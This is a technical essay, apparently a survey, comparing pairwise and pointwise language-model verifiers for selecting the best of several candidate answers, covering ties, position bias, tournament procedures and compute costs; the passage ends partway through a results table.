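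With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier on Terminal-Bench, 26.7% of pairs tied after one written judgement, and 5.5% still tied after averaging 16 written ratings. Expected ratings removed the ties. Their pairwise accuracy, as reported earlier, was 74.7% with one judgement and 77.5% with 16.

One task, called query-optimize, shows what a tie can hide. The agent has to rewrite a slow database query so that it runs faster and returns the same output. The successful attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. The failed attempt gave up on the original, copied the database, added indexes to the copy and got its reference output there. Gemini's reasoning reliably pointed out this flaw, but in mild terms, and the ratings usually came out equal. Kwok and colleagues repeated the judgement 100 times:

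| Score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rating, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected rating, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected rating, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

With a coin flip for each tie, the written ratings would have been right 56 times, so the probabilities add real information here. They also turn some ties into errors. All 12 decisive written ratings were right, so a system that repeated the call until the ratings differed would have done well on this pair, at an average of about eight calls. (Twelve is a small number, and a true error rate of 20% could still have produced no errors.)

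Across all pairs, the benefit is harder to find. Kwok and colleagues count a tie as a failure, which penalises written ratings even though breaking ties at random would get about half of them right. Their figures for GPT-5.5 allow a fairer comparison. In the last column, the probabilities come from Gemini, which takes GPT-5.5's reasoning as input.

| Judgements averaged | Written ratings, ties count as failures | Tied pairs | Written ratings, half credit for ties | Expected ratings through Gemini |
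|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Giving half credit for ties removes the whole advantage of expected ratings over written ones, and the same seems to hold for Gemini's own ratings. With 16 judgements, its written ratings were about 74.7% accurate, similar to its expected ratings with one judgement. Half credit for the 5.5% of ties raises that to 77.4%, almost the same as the 77.5% for expected ratings. Query-optimize is evidently a favourable case.

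The method may help more on other material. In a test on 500 pairs of robot videos, Qwen 3.6 had to pick the robot that had made more progress. Its written ratings were right 70.8% of the time and its expected ratings 87.4%. Ties could explain that gap only if about a third of the pairs had tied.

### The argument from a common scale

Singh and colleagues argue that separate scores fail because no common scale of quality exists. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which each item has a hidden strength and the chance that one beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. Adding 10 to every strength does not change the predictions, so comparisons cannot determine an item's absolute level. They infer that a verifier asked for an absolute score has no reference point for it, and that its scores will be poorly calibrated across contexts.

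That is a good reason to distrust a score threshold but a weaker one to distrust selection, because shifting the scores of all of a problem's candidates by the same amount does not change their order.

A narrower version of the argument does bear on selection. The verifier's standard might drift from call to call, so that a 7 in one call means what an 8 means in the next. Separate scores then contain an error $u$ for how strict each call happened to be:

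$$s_A = q_A + u_1 + e_A, \qquad s_B = q_B + u_2 + e_B$$

Here $q$ is a candidate's quality and $e$ is the remaining error. In a pairwise call both ratings share the same $u$, so it cancels when the system subtracts one rating from the other. The verifier from earlier orders 76% of pairs correctly. If half of its error variance comes from $u$, putting the candidates side by side would raise its accuracy to 84%. Judging each candidate twice in separate calls and averaging the ratings would achieve the same accuracy, since this also halves the error variance, but it takes four calls instead of one. None of the experiments here measures $u$, so the size of this effect is a guess.

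### Other explanations

Landesberg found that agreement rose by 20 points when GPT-5 compared replies directly instead of scoring them separately. Most of that gain came from having fewer ties. The published figures imply that about 58% of the pairs with a clear reference preference had tied on separate scores. Direct comparison was right on about 78% of those pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip, which accounts for about 16 of the 20 points. The rest came from pairs that had not tied, where accuracy rose from 75% to about 84%.

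So comparison did more than break ties, but breaking ties helped most. A builder can also reduce ties without comparing candidates, by taking expected ratings or averaging several judgements of each one. If a pairwise verifier beats a pointwise one that gives coarse written ratings, comparison is therefore not necessarily the better method.

A more appealing explanation is that a second candidate directs the verifier to where the two differ. In one example that Singh and colleagues give from SWE-bench Lite, two patches add the same check to a plotting library, but one fails to indent the line beneath it. Pairwise selection chose the working patch, while pointwise selection chose the broken one. Singh and colleagues suggest that having both patches helped the verifier detect the missing indentation.

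The printed rankings suggest a simpler explanation, which is that list order broke ties between equal scores. The pointwise ranking of the eight patches, numbered from 0 to 7, is 0, 1, 4, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7. That looks like two groups of equal scores, each in list order. If so, the working patch (number 4) shared the top score with the broken patch (number 0) and lost only because it came later in the list. The two other examples of a pointwise failure have the same pattern, as does the example of a pointwise success, which may therefore have been luck. Comparison still separated patches that the scores did not, but the examples don't show that the verifier found the decisive line. If comparison helps by drawing the verifier's attention to differences, its advantage should be largest when the candidates are nearly identical. Grouping test results by how much the candidates overlap could check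 this.

Pairwise methods also tend to have the verifier read each candidate more often. In one of the budgets that Singh and colleagues use, 48 comparisons among 16 candidates put each candidate in six prompts on average, while their pointwise verifier reads it once. The extra readings can improve accuracy by themselves. If half of a verifier's error variance recurs from one judgement to the next, averaging six judgements raises its pairwise accuracy from 76% to 82%. A fair test has to give the pointwise verifier the same number of readings or tokens. Extra reading can't explain Landesberg's result on matched pairs, since GPT-5 read each reply once in both conditions.

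The remaining possibility is that comparison reduces the errors specific to each candidate. Indirect evidence comes from *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of how reliably model judges rank AI systems. In its pairwise part, four judges compared each of 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 prompts. They judged every pair in both orders and repeated the procedure once.

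Anand splits the variation in the results into parts. One part, $\sigma_s^2$, reflects real differences between systems. Another, $\sigma_{sj}^2$, reflects individual judges' likings for particular systems. More prompts average out most kinds of error, but they can't average out one judge's liking for one system. With a single judge and unlimited prompts, reliability therefore approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

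This ceiling was 0.986 for comparisons (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). For separate scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn chat prompts, it was 0.600 with a panel of nine judges and 0.798 with the current six. Judges apparently agree much more about whether a system beats GPT-4o-mini than about what score it deserves.

The contrast is smaller than those numbers suggest. With the six current judges, pointwise scores reached ceilings of 0.918 and 0.929 on two other sets of prompts, and the lower bound for comparisons falls to 0.824 without the oldest systems. These figures conflict with Anand's statement that even the lower bounds for comparisons exceed every pointwise ceiling in the study. The two parts of the study also used different systems, and a wide range of systems makes any method look reliable. More importantly for selection, the ceiling describes a verdict averaged over many prompts.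 Best-of-N selection concerns one problem, so errors that would cancel over hundreds of prompts remain.

### Position bias

Anand also found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first than when the same reply came second. The advantage differed between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so subtracting a constant would not remove it.

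In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench. They showed each pair of replies in both orders and calculated the bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the reply shown first.

| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
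| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

Larger and newer models tend to have less bias, but not reliably. The researchers predicted that three models that reason before answering would each have a bias below 0.05, but only one did.

These figures understate how many verdicts depend on order. Suppose a judge picks the reply shown first in both orders on a share $a$ of the pairs, picks the reply shown second in both orders on a share $b$, and is consistent on the rest. The reply shown first then wins a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$ of all verdicts, and the bias is the excess over one half. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the verifier in most of Kwok and colleagues' experiments, a bias of 0.125 means that $a$ and $b$ differ by 0.25, so position decided at least a quarter of the pairs. A judge that often follows position can still have a bias near zero if it favours the two slots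 equally.

The bias also depends on the material being judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks nearly neutral in the table, but *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on pairs of news summaries and found 908 pairs on which its preference changed with the order. It chose the summary shown second in both orders on 794 of them, and the summary shown first in both orders on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, split much more evenly between the two positions. A published bias figure is therefore a poor substitute for testing the verifier on the candidates it will judge.

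### Asking in both orders

The usual remedy is to run every comparison twice, with the candidates swapped. If the verifier returns ratings, the system averages each candidate's two ratings, which cancels any fixed bonus for the first slot. The cancellation is incomplete if a rating has reached the top of the scale. If the verifier picks a winner instead, the system accepts it only when both orders agree and otherwise records a tie.

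In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, judges compared search results of known relevance in both orders, and between about 24% and over 45% of pairs ended as ties because the preference flipped when the order was swapped. The less relevant result rarely won in both orders. Ties were more common when the two results were closer in relevance. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes position bias as strongest when the difference in quality is small. A fixed bonus for one position would have this effect, because it would outweigh small differences but not large ones.

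Averaging a judge's choices over both orders removes its overall preference for one position, but the averaged choices are still less sensitive to quality than an unbiased judge's would be. Suppose that a judge prefers the first candidate with probability $\sigma(d + \beta)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $d$ is the first candidate's advantage in quality and $\beta$ is the bonus for coming first. If one candidate is better by 0.5 and there is no bias, it wins 62% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, it wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, an average of only 55%. *OSCAR* (2026) found the same loss of sensitivity in real judgements. After averaging over both orders, Llama-4-Scout's measured sensitivity to differences in quality was 54% of its value in a model that accounts for position, and gemma-3n-E4B's was 71%. A strongly biased judge therefore needs more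 comparisons to reach the same certainty, even with balanced orders.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. With more than two candidates, a system can instead show each candidate first about as often as second across different opponents, as Kwok and colleagues do in the first round of their tournament. Only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit of published system comparisons controlled the order.

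### Verdicts that change on repetition

A judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare one reply from GPT-4o with one from GPT-4o-mini for each of 29 questions. The judges repeated each comparison 50 times at the default temperature, and also scored each reply separately 50 times.

The study defines the flip rate as the share of trials that depart from the most common verdict. It averaged 13.6% but varied widely across questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of the questions had a flip rate above 20%. The highest was 56%, meaning that the most common verdict appeared in only 44% of the trials. This was possible because the judge could also declare a tie, which made three verdicts available. A majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial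 majority with 95% probability. This measures how stable the verdict is rather than how accurate, since the majority can be wrong.

Yagubyan chose pairs close in quality, with both replies averaging above 9 out of 10, so these rates are probably higher than in a typical selection task. The order of the replies also varied at random between trials, so some of the flips may reflect position bias rather than chance. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, which repeating the original prompt would not have revealed.

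The study also reports a first-position bias for GPT-4o-mini, because "A" won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. This result is hard to interpret because "A" could mean the first slot or one of the two replies. If it means the first slot, the judge must have chosen the same slot in all 50 randomly ordered trials on each of the eight questions that had no flips, whichever reply was in it. If it means one of the replies, the 21 wins may reflect a preference for one model's writing. *BayesJudge* found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot on news summaries.

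Consistent verdicts are not necessarily good. In Norman and colleagues' tests at temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, with reliability above 0.95, but they also had the most position bias of the judges tested. Caching can also make judges look more consistent than they are. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeated calls had initially returned a stored copy of the first response, which made every judge look perfectly consistent.

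### Choosing between near-equals

The judges in Yagubyan's study often picked a clear winner between replies that they scored almost equally when rating each one separately. The average gap in score was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that comparison can turn weak or nonexistent differences into a verdict.

Landesberg's results suggest otherwise, because GPT-5 usually picked the better reply even when its separate scores had tied. Accuracy rose with the size of the true difference, from 66.3% on the smallest differences to 94.1% on the largest. Yagubyan's data have no reference labels, so they can't show whether the winners were better. Both accounts may be right for different pairs. A judge that has to choose will detect some differences that its scores miss, but it will also pick a winner when neither reply is better.

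An arbitrary choice between two correct programs doesn't harm selection. Choosing arbitrarily between two incorrect ones is also harmless by itself, but it gives one of them a win, which counts the same as a win over a correct program in a system that only counts wins.

Comparisons can also contradict each other. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, describe cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and contradictory ties, in which it ties A with B and B with C but not A with C. Separate scores can't produce either pattern, because any set of numbers has an order. To reduce these contradictions, Huang et al. reword each prompt several ways and discard the versions that produce many cycles.

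### Length, style and other distractions

When a verifier compares two candidates, its judgement may depend on their most visible difference, which need not be correctness. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested this on 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar and 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. In each adversarial pair, one reply follows the instruction, and the other looks better but does not follow it.

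| Judge | Adversarial, separate scores | Adversarial, comparison | Ordinary, separate scores | Ordinary, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparison did worse than separate scoring on the adversarial pairs and better on the ordinary ones. On the adversarial pairs, it trailed by 16 points with the weakest judge but by only two points, or six pairs, with GPT-4o. All four judges are now old, and the trend suggests that the gap would be small for a current model. The separate scores for the adversarial pairs used token probabilities, which prevent most ties. Those for the ordinary pairs were plain ratings, so ties may partly explain why separate scoring did worse there.

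The judges often noticed the flaw in a reply but gave it too little weight. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the flaw in the reply that won. Gemini made a similar error on query-optimize, where it described the flaw and then rated the attempts equally.

Their remedy is to have the judge analyse each reply in a separate call, then compare the replies with both analyses in the prompt. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as when it scored each reply separately. Asking for both analyses within one pairwise prompt gave only 68.7%, so making them in separate calls seems to matter. But the method lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ordinary pairs by three percentage points. In a tournament, the method adds only modest computation because the system can reuse each candidate's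 analysis in all of its comparisons.

In a later test, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) gave the weaker outputs distracting features that the judge was known to favor. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. Coarse scores are hard to change, which may explain some of the difference. Tripathi and colleagues warn that a generator can exploit such features, so the risk is greatest when the generator is trained to win comparisons. Samples from a single generator without that training usually share a style, so they differ less in the features that trigger this kind of bias.

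The bias toward longer replies in particular may have weakened. Norman and colleagues report a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, and contrast this with the large effects reported in 2023. These correlations are suspiciously small. Even an ideal judge would favour longer replies somewhat if they tended to be better, and chance alone should produce correlations of around 0.02 in a sample of 2,391 pairs. The study may have cancelled part of the effect by the way it combined the two orders.

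When comparing code, a verifier can similarly favor a patch because it looks thorough. In one SWE-bench example from Singh and colleagues, the correct patch changed a few lines in one file, but pairwise selection preferred a patch that edited two files, added an extra condition and broke something else. The researchers prompt the verifier to prefer the more robust solution when both appear correct, which may have encouraged that choice.

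## Turning comparisons into one choice

A system that selects by comparison needs a procedure for choosing which pairs to compare and combining the results. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, and most procedures compare only some of them.

| Procedure for 16 candidates | Comparisons | Calls if each pair is judged in both orders | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| V1-Infer, three comparisons per candidate | 48 | 96 | about 6 |
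| Pivot tournament, three pivots | up to 58 | up to 116 | 2 |
| All pairs | 120 | 240 | 1 |

All the calls in a round can run at the same time, so the last column largely determines how long a user waits.

### Knockout

The system pairs the 16 candidates at random, keeps the eight winners, pairs those, and continues until one is left. That takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons. Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so a knockout among $N$ candidates takes $N-1$ comparisons.

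In a knockout tournament, a single wrong judgement can eliminate the best candidate. Suppose that only one of 16 candidates is correct, and that the verifier picks it over an incorrect one with probability $a$. The correct candidate has to win four matches, so if the errors are independent it survives with probability $a^4$, which is 41% at $a = 0.8$ and 66% at $a = 0.9$. Doubling the pool adds a round, which multiplies the probability by $a$ again.

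The odds are much better with several correct candidates, because a match between two of them always sends a correct one through. The same assumptions and a random draw give these chances of returning a correct candidate:

| Correct candidates among 16 | Random pick | Knockout, $a = 0.8$ | Knockout, $a = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 41% | 66% |
| 2 | 13% | 63% | 85% |
| 4 | 25% | 83% | 96% |

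The draw affects the chance that a correct candidate wins. With two correct candidates and $a = 0.8$, that chance is 51% if they meet in the first round and 66% if they start in opposite halves.

The 41% may be too low, because verifiers are more accurate on some problems than others. If a verifier picks the correct candidate in every match on half of the problems and in 60% of matches on the other half, $a$ still averages 0.8, but a lone correct candidate survives 56% of the time.

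Repeating judgements can make each match more reliable, and this works best in the late rounds. A lone correct candidate has to win every round, but the first round has eight matches and the final only one. Taking the majority of three independent judgements raises $a$ from 0.8 to 0.896. Doing this in the last two rounds adds six calls and raises the candidate's chance of winning the tournament from 41% to 51%, while doing it in the first round adds 16 calls and raises that chance only to 46%.

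Real verifiers gain less from repeated judgements, because they repeat many of their errors. Kwok and colleagues measured an accuracy of 74.7% with one judgement and 77.5% with 16. At those accuracies, a lone correct candidate's chance of winning four matches rises only from 31% to 36%.

### A vote in each match

A system can also compare candidates on several aspects in each match. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) compare the two candidates using five prompts, one for each aspect. For competition mathematics, the aspects are units, overall quality and clarity, mistakes, domain knowledge, and edge cases. The model can answer "no preference" to any prompt, and the candidate with more votes advances.

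The system runs every prompt with the two candidates in both orders. If the two answers disagree, it assigns that vote at random, which probably adds more noise than abstaining would. Counting both orders, a match takes ten calls, so a knockout among 16 candidates takes 150. The main experiments use eight candidates and 70 calls.

Guan and Du compared this method with knockouts in which the verifier judges only which solution is better, and with a pointwise method in which it approves or rejects each candidate separately on each of the same five aspects. The table gives their results for solutions by GPT-5.2, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the verifier. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and the chess task is to legally complete the last move of an unfinished game.

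| Method, eight candidates | Calls | AIME | HMMT | Chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 66.0% | 26.9% | 52.7% |
| Knockout, one general question | 14 | 66.7% | 28.0% | 59.3% |
| Knockout, general question asked five times | 70 | 69.3% | 31.2% | 61.7% |
| Separate approvals by aspect | 40 | 78.0% | 36.6% | 62.0% |
| Knockout with a vote by aspect | 70 | 82.7% | 39.8% | 70.0% |

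On the two mathematics sets, the questions the verifier was asked mattered more than whether it saw one candidate or two. On AIME, asking about five aspects instead of repeating the general question five times gained 13 points, while switching from separate approvals to comparisons gained less than five. Knockouts that used the general question did worse than separate approvals on all three sets, even with more calls.

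Comparison has its clearest advantage on the chess task, where it leads separate approvals by eight points (95% interval 4.3 to 12.7). On HMMT it leads by three problems out of 93, and the interval includes zero. When Guan and Du redrew the bracket five times, the HMMT score ranged from 36.6% to 40.9%, so an unlucky draw could erase the lead.

With 16 candidates, 53 of the 93 HMMT problems had no correct candidate, and the knockout chose a correct one on 39 of the other 40. This is surprisingly good, since the vote picked the correct solution in only 83% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. Either most of those 40 problems had several correct candidates, or the method was lucky.

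Because the aspects are prompts, a user can add one for another preference. Adding a conciseness prompt with triple weight shortened the selected AIME solutions by 13% to 16%. Accuracy on the two mathematics sets never fell by more than three problems in these tests.

### V1-Infer

Singh and colleagues designed V1-Infer, the selection procedure in *V1*, to give every candidate several comparisons without judging all pairs. It resembles the Swiss system in chess tournaments, where nobody is eliminated and each round pairs players with similar records. With 16 candidates and a budget of 48 comparisons, it works as follows:

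1. Every candidate starts with a score of 0.5.
2. In the coverage phase, the system first forms eight random pairs. It then pairs each candidate that has met fewer than two opponents with a new opponent whose score is as close as possible. This phase takes about 16 comparisons.
3. In the Swiss phase, the system sorts the candidates by score and works down the list. It pairs each free candidate with whichever of the next eight in the list has the closest score. A round takes eight comparisons, so the remaining budget pays for about four rounds.
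4. The system updates the scores after every round and returns the candidate with the highest score at the end.

If the verifier's ratings for the two candidates, on its scale from 1 to 10, are $r_i$ and $r_j$, the comparison has weight

$$w_{ij} = \max\!\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ 0.1\right)$$

and a candidate's score is its weighted win rate,

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

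where $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose that a candidate wins one comparison 9 to 3, loses another 6 to 7 and ties a third. The weights are 0.67, 0.11 and 0.1, so its score is 0.82. Its ordinary win rate, with half credit for the tie, would be 0.5.

The weights affect a candidate's score only when its results are mixed. A candidate that wins every comparison by one point scores 1.0, and so does one that wins every comparison by nine. Wins over very poor opponents can also count too much, since beating a bad program 9 to 1 carries much more weight than beating a good one 9 to 8. Pairing candidates with similar scores reduces this problem because later opponents are closer in strength.

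The paper's text describes the Swiss phase as choosing among pairs that have not yet been compared. But the pseudocode prioritizes pairs by score gap and uses earlier comparisons only to break ties, so an implementation that follows the pseudocode may compare the same two candidates again.

Singh and colleagues justify the pairing rule by how informative each comparison is. The result is less predictable when two candidates are close than when one is far ahead, so it provides more information about their order. But finding one correct candidate doesn't require a full ranking. Each Swiss round still pairs the candidates at the bottom, which have little chance of being selected, and the tournament can use several calls to compare two correct programs at the top, although either would do.

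Singh and colleagues compared the rule with random pairing at the same budget. GPT-OSS-20B wrote and judged 16 programs for each of the 131 problems in LiveCodeBench-v6, a set of competitive programming problems. V1-Infer selected a correct program for 76.3% of the problems and random pairing for 72.5%, a difference of five problems. In their slides for the ICML 2026 conference, they give a lead of 6.1 points, or eight problems, for the same model, problems and budget. They also report that V1-Infer was ahead at every budget they tried. Its advantage seems reasonably secure, but judging by the two figures, the size of that advantage appears to vary from run to run.

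### The pivot tournament

Kwok and colleagues concentrate the comparisons on a few leading candidates, which they call pivots. With 16 candidates and three pivots, the procedure has three stages:

1. **Ring pass.** The system arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares each one with its two neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second.
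2. **Pivot selection.** The three candidates with the best average results become the pivots.
3. **Pivot rounds.** The system compares each of the other 13 candidates with each pivot (39 comparisons) and the pivots with one another (3). It then returns the candidate with the best average over all its comparisons.

For $N$ candidates and $k$ pivots, the total is

$$N + k(N-k) + \binom{k}{2}$$

which is 16 + 39 + 3 = 58 here. The published algorithm skips pairs that it already compared in the ring pass. Since each pivot has two neighbours in the circle, the actual number is between 52 and 54.

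A win does not count as a full point. The verifier's scores $R_i$ and $R_j$ lie between 0 and 1, and candidate $i$ receives

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}$$

from the comparison, while $j$ receives the rest. A lead of 0.3 earns 0.57, and even the largest possible lead earns only 0.73. Over this range the formula is almost a straight line, so the final ranking is close to a ranking by average lead over opponents.

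Candidates outside the pivot set are at a disadvantage. A pivot is compared with all 15 other candidates, including the weak ones, while a non-pivot is compared with the three pivots and at most two others. Dividing by the number of comparisons does not correct for the difference in the strength of opponents. A correct candidate that misses the pivot set after its two ring comparisons can still win, but it needs to do well against the pivots. Using more pivots makes such a miss less likely.

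Kwok and colleagues tested the procedure on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with 20 candidates each. The total comparisons they report imply that only about 70 tasks needed a selection, presumably because the candidates for each of the other tasks either all passed or all failed. The table divides their totals by that number.

| Procedure | Comparisons per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (Pass@1) | 0 | 52.6% |
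| V1-Infer | 20 | 64.6% |
| V1-Infer | 60 | 65.6% |
| V1-Infer | 100 | 65.9% |
| V1-Infer | 140 | 65.5% |
| One pivot | 37 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 68 | 66.2% |
| Five pivots | 96 | 66.3% |
| Seven pivots | 119 | 66.7% |
| Nine pivots | 140 | 67.1% |
| All pairs | 190 | 67.4% |

The first 20 comparisons add 12 points, and the next 170 add less than three. The pivot tournament scores slightly higher than V1-Infer at similar budgets, but its lead is only about half a task at 60 to 70 comparisons and a task and a half at 140 (one task is worth 1.1 points). For a builder with a limited budget, comparing the candidates at all seems to matter much more here than the exact procedure.

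### All pairs and circular preferences

The procedure that uses the most comparisons judges every pair and picks the candidate with the most wins, so one wrong judgement no longer eliminates a candidate. If $a = 0.8$, a lone correct candidate wins 12 of its 15 comparisons on average, while the incorrect ones average 7.2 wins. The correct candidate finishes first roughly three times in four if the errors are independent and comparisons between incorrect candidates are coin flips. If the verifier consistently favours one wrong answer, that answer can win all 14 comparisons against the other wrong ones, and the correct candidate will usually lose.

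Guan and Du ran all 28 comparisons among eight candidates for each of 300 chess-move problems. At least one candidate was correct on 240 problems. Choosing the candidate with the most wins across all pairs gave a correct answer on 227 of them, and an ordinary knockout did so on 210. A double-elimination tournament, in which a candidate is eliminated after two losses, gave a correct answer on 217, and a three-round Swiss tournament on 211. Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the available signal and keep it as their default. The knockout uses a quarter of the comparisons, but comparing all pairs recovered 17 of the 30 problems on which the knockout had missed a correct candidate.

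Circular preferences are a further problem. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and that only A is correct. In a knockout where one of the three skips the first match, the result depends on the draw. A wins only if B and C meet first. If A meets B first, it wins and then loses to C, and if it meets C first, it loses immediately. Comparing all three pairs shows the conflict but doesn't resolve it, since each candidate has one win, so the system needs the rating gaps or further judgements to choose.

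Guan and Du checked every set of three candidates for circular preferences. Depending on the aspect being judged, they found them in 2.5% to 6.8% of sets with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.3% to 10.8% with GPT-5-mini. Both models were least consistent on questions about edge cases. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce circular preferences in 25% of sets, so 10.8% is substantial. Sixteen candidates contain 560 sets of three, so a 5% rate means about 28 circular sets per problem.

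Many circles do no harm, because all three candidates are correct or all three are wrong, and it doesn't matter which one is selected. A circle that mixes correct and incorrect candidates always includes at least one comparison in which an incorrect candidate beat a correct one, so pairwise accuracy already counts that error.

The measured rates apply to each aspect separately, so they don't show how often the combined vote runs in a circle. A vote can do this even if the ranking on every aspect is consistent. Suppose the candidates rank A, B, C on one aspect, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. A then beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one.

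### A knockout followed by repeated scoring

With hundreds of candidates, comparing all pairs is impractical, and so is judging every candidate many times. Mahdavi and colleagues run a knockout until a chosen number of candidates remain. The verifier then gives each survivor several pointwise scores, and the system returns the one with the highest average score.

Their largest experiment starts with 256 proofs. Four knockout rounds reduce these to 16 in 240 comparisons, and judging each survivor 32 times takes another 512 calls, for a total of 752. Judging all 256 proofs 32 times each would take 8,192 calls, and comparing all pairs would take 32,640. A smaller version with 16 candidates could find four survivors in 12 comparisons and then judge each one nine times, for a total of 48 calls, the same as V1-Infer.

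The knockout stage still limits what the scoring can achieve. If $a = 0.8$ and only one of the 256 proofs is correct, that proof reaches the last 16 only 41% of the time, and scoring cannot recover it if it is eliminated. The method makes most sense when the pool contains several correct proofs. The knockout then removes many weak proofs with few calls, and the repeated judgements separate the stronger ones more carefully.

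The evidence for the hybrid is promising but limited. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-OSS-120B with the hybrid solved every problem in all eight runs. On problems with a final answer, Mahdavi and colleagues report that the hybrid matched or beat the knockout alone and clearly beat majority vote. For proofs, they tested one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, chosen for being near the limit of the model's ability. The hybrid selected a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the additional computation never did. With only one problem, we can't tell how much of that gain came from combining the two methods and how much from using more computation.

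### Counting the cost

The number of calls can be much larger than the number of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues use 24 calls per comparison. At that rate, a pivot tournament with 54 comparisons takes 1,296 calls.

Pairwise calls are also longer. If the problem has $p$ tokens and each candidate has $s$, a pointwise call has about $p + s$ input tokens and a pairwise call has about $p + 2s$. The difference is small when a long problem has short answers, but the pairwise call is almost twice as long when the candidates are long records of an agent's work. Guan and Du estimate that their knockout uses up to about four times as many input tokens as separate approvals by the same aspects, because each call contains two solutions and each pair is judged in both orders.

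Providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so a verifier's reasoning often costs more than its input. Suppose the problem is 500 tokens long, each candidate is 1,500, and a written token costs five times as much as a read one. If the verifier writes 4,000 tokens to judge one candidate and 6,000 to compare two, a pairwise call costs about 1.5 times as much as a pointwise call. For the price of 48 comparisons, a system could make about 73 pointwise calls, or four or five judgements of each of the 16 candidates. The ratio depends on how much the verifier writes, so a tester should measure it on real calls.

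Matching the two methods by how many times they read candidates would instead allow six pointwise judgements of each candidate. That would be fair if reading used nearly all of the compute, but it favours the pointwise verifier if most of the compute goes to written reasoning.

Singh and colleagues count generation and verification calls together. Generating 16 candidates and making 48 comparisons takes 64 calls, so in the matched test their pointwise verifier gets 32 candidates and judges each one once. This is a reasonable test for someone with a fixed number of calls, but counting generation and verification calls equally makes sense only if they take similar amounts of compute and time. One attempt by an agent may involve dozens of model calls and a long wait for programs to run. The matched test also changes the pool, since 32 candidates are more likely to include a correct one but also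 contain more wrong ones that might score higher. Judging the original 16 candidates three times each would also take 64 calls, and would let the pointwise verifier average its scores without changing the candidates.

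## Results when both forms judge the same candidates

The cleanest way to compare the two forms is to give one verifier the same candidates twice and change only the prompt, but published tests rarely do exactly that. Most also give the pairwise method more calls, each covering two candidates, so the verifier reads every candidate several times instead of once. The pairwise method did better in most tests on code, short-answer mathematics and open-ended tasks. On written proofs, where the pointwise verifier got many more calls, neither form was clearly better.

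### Code

Singh and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. Each model wrote 16 candidates per problem, then judged them in two ways. In the pointwise version, it rated each candidate once from 1 to 10, which took 16 calls. In the pairwise version, it rated two candidates per call on the same scale, using up to 48 calls. V1-Infer chose the pairs, mostly matching candidates with similar results in earlier comparisons. For SWE-bench Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote and judged eight patches per issue.

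| Test | Generator and verifier | Gain from comparison, in points | In problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 165 problems | GPT-OSS-20B | 7.3 | 12 |
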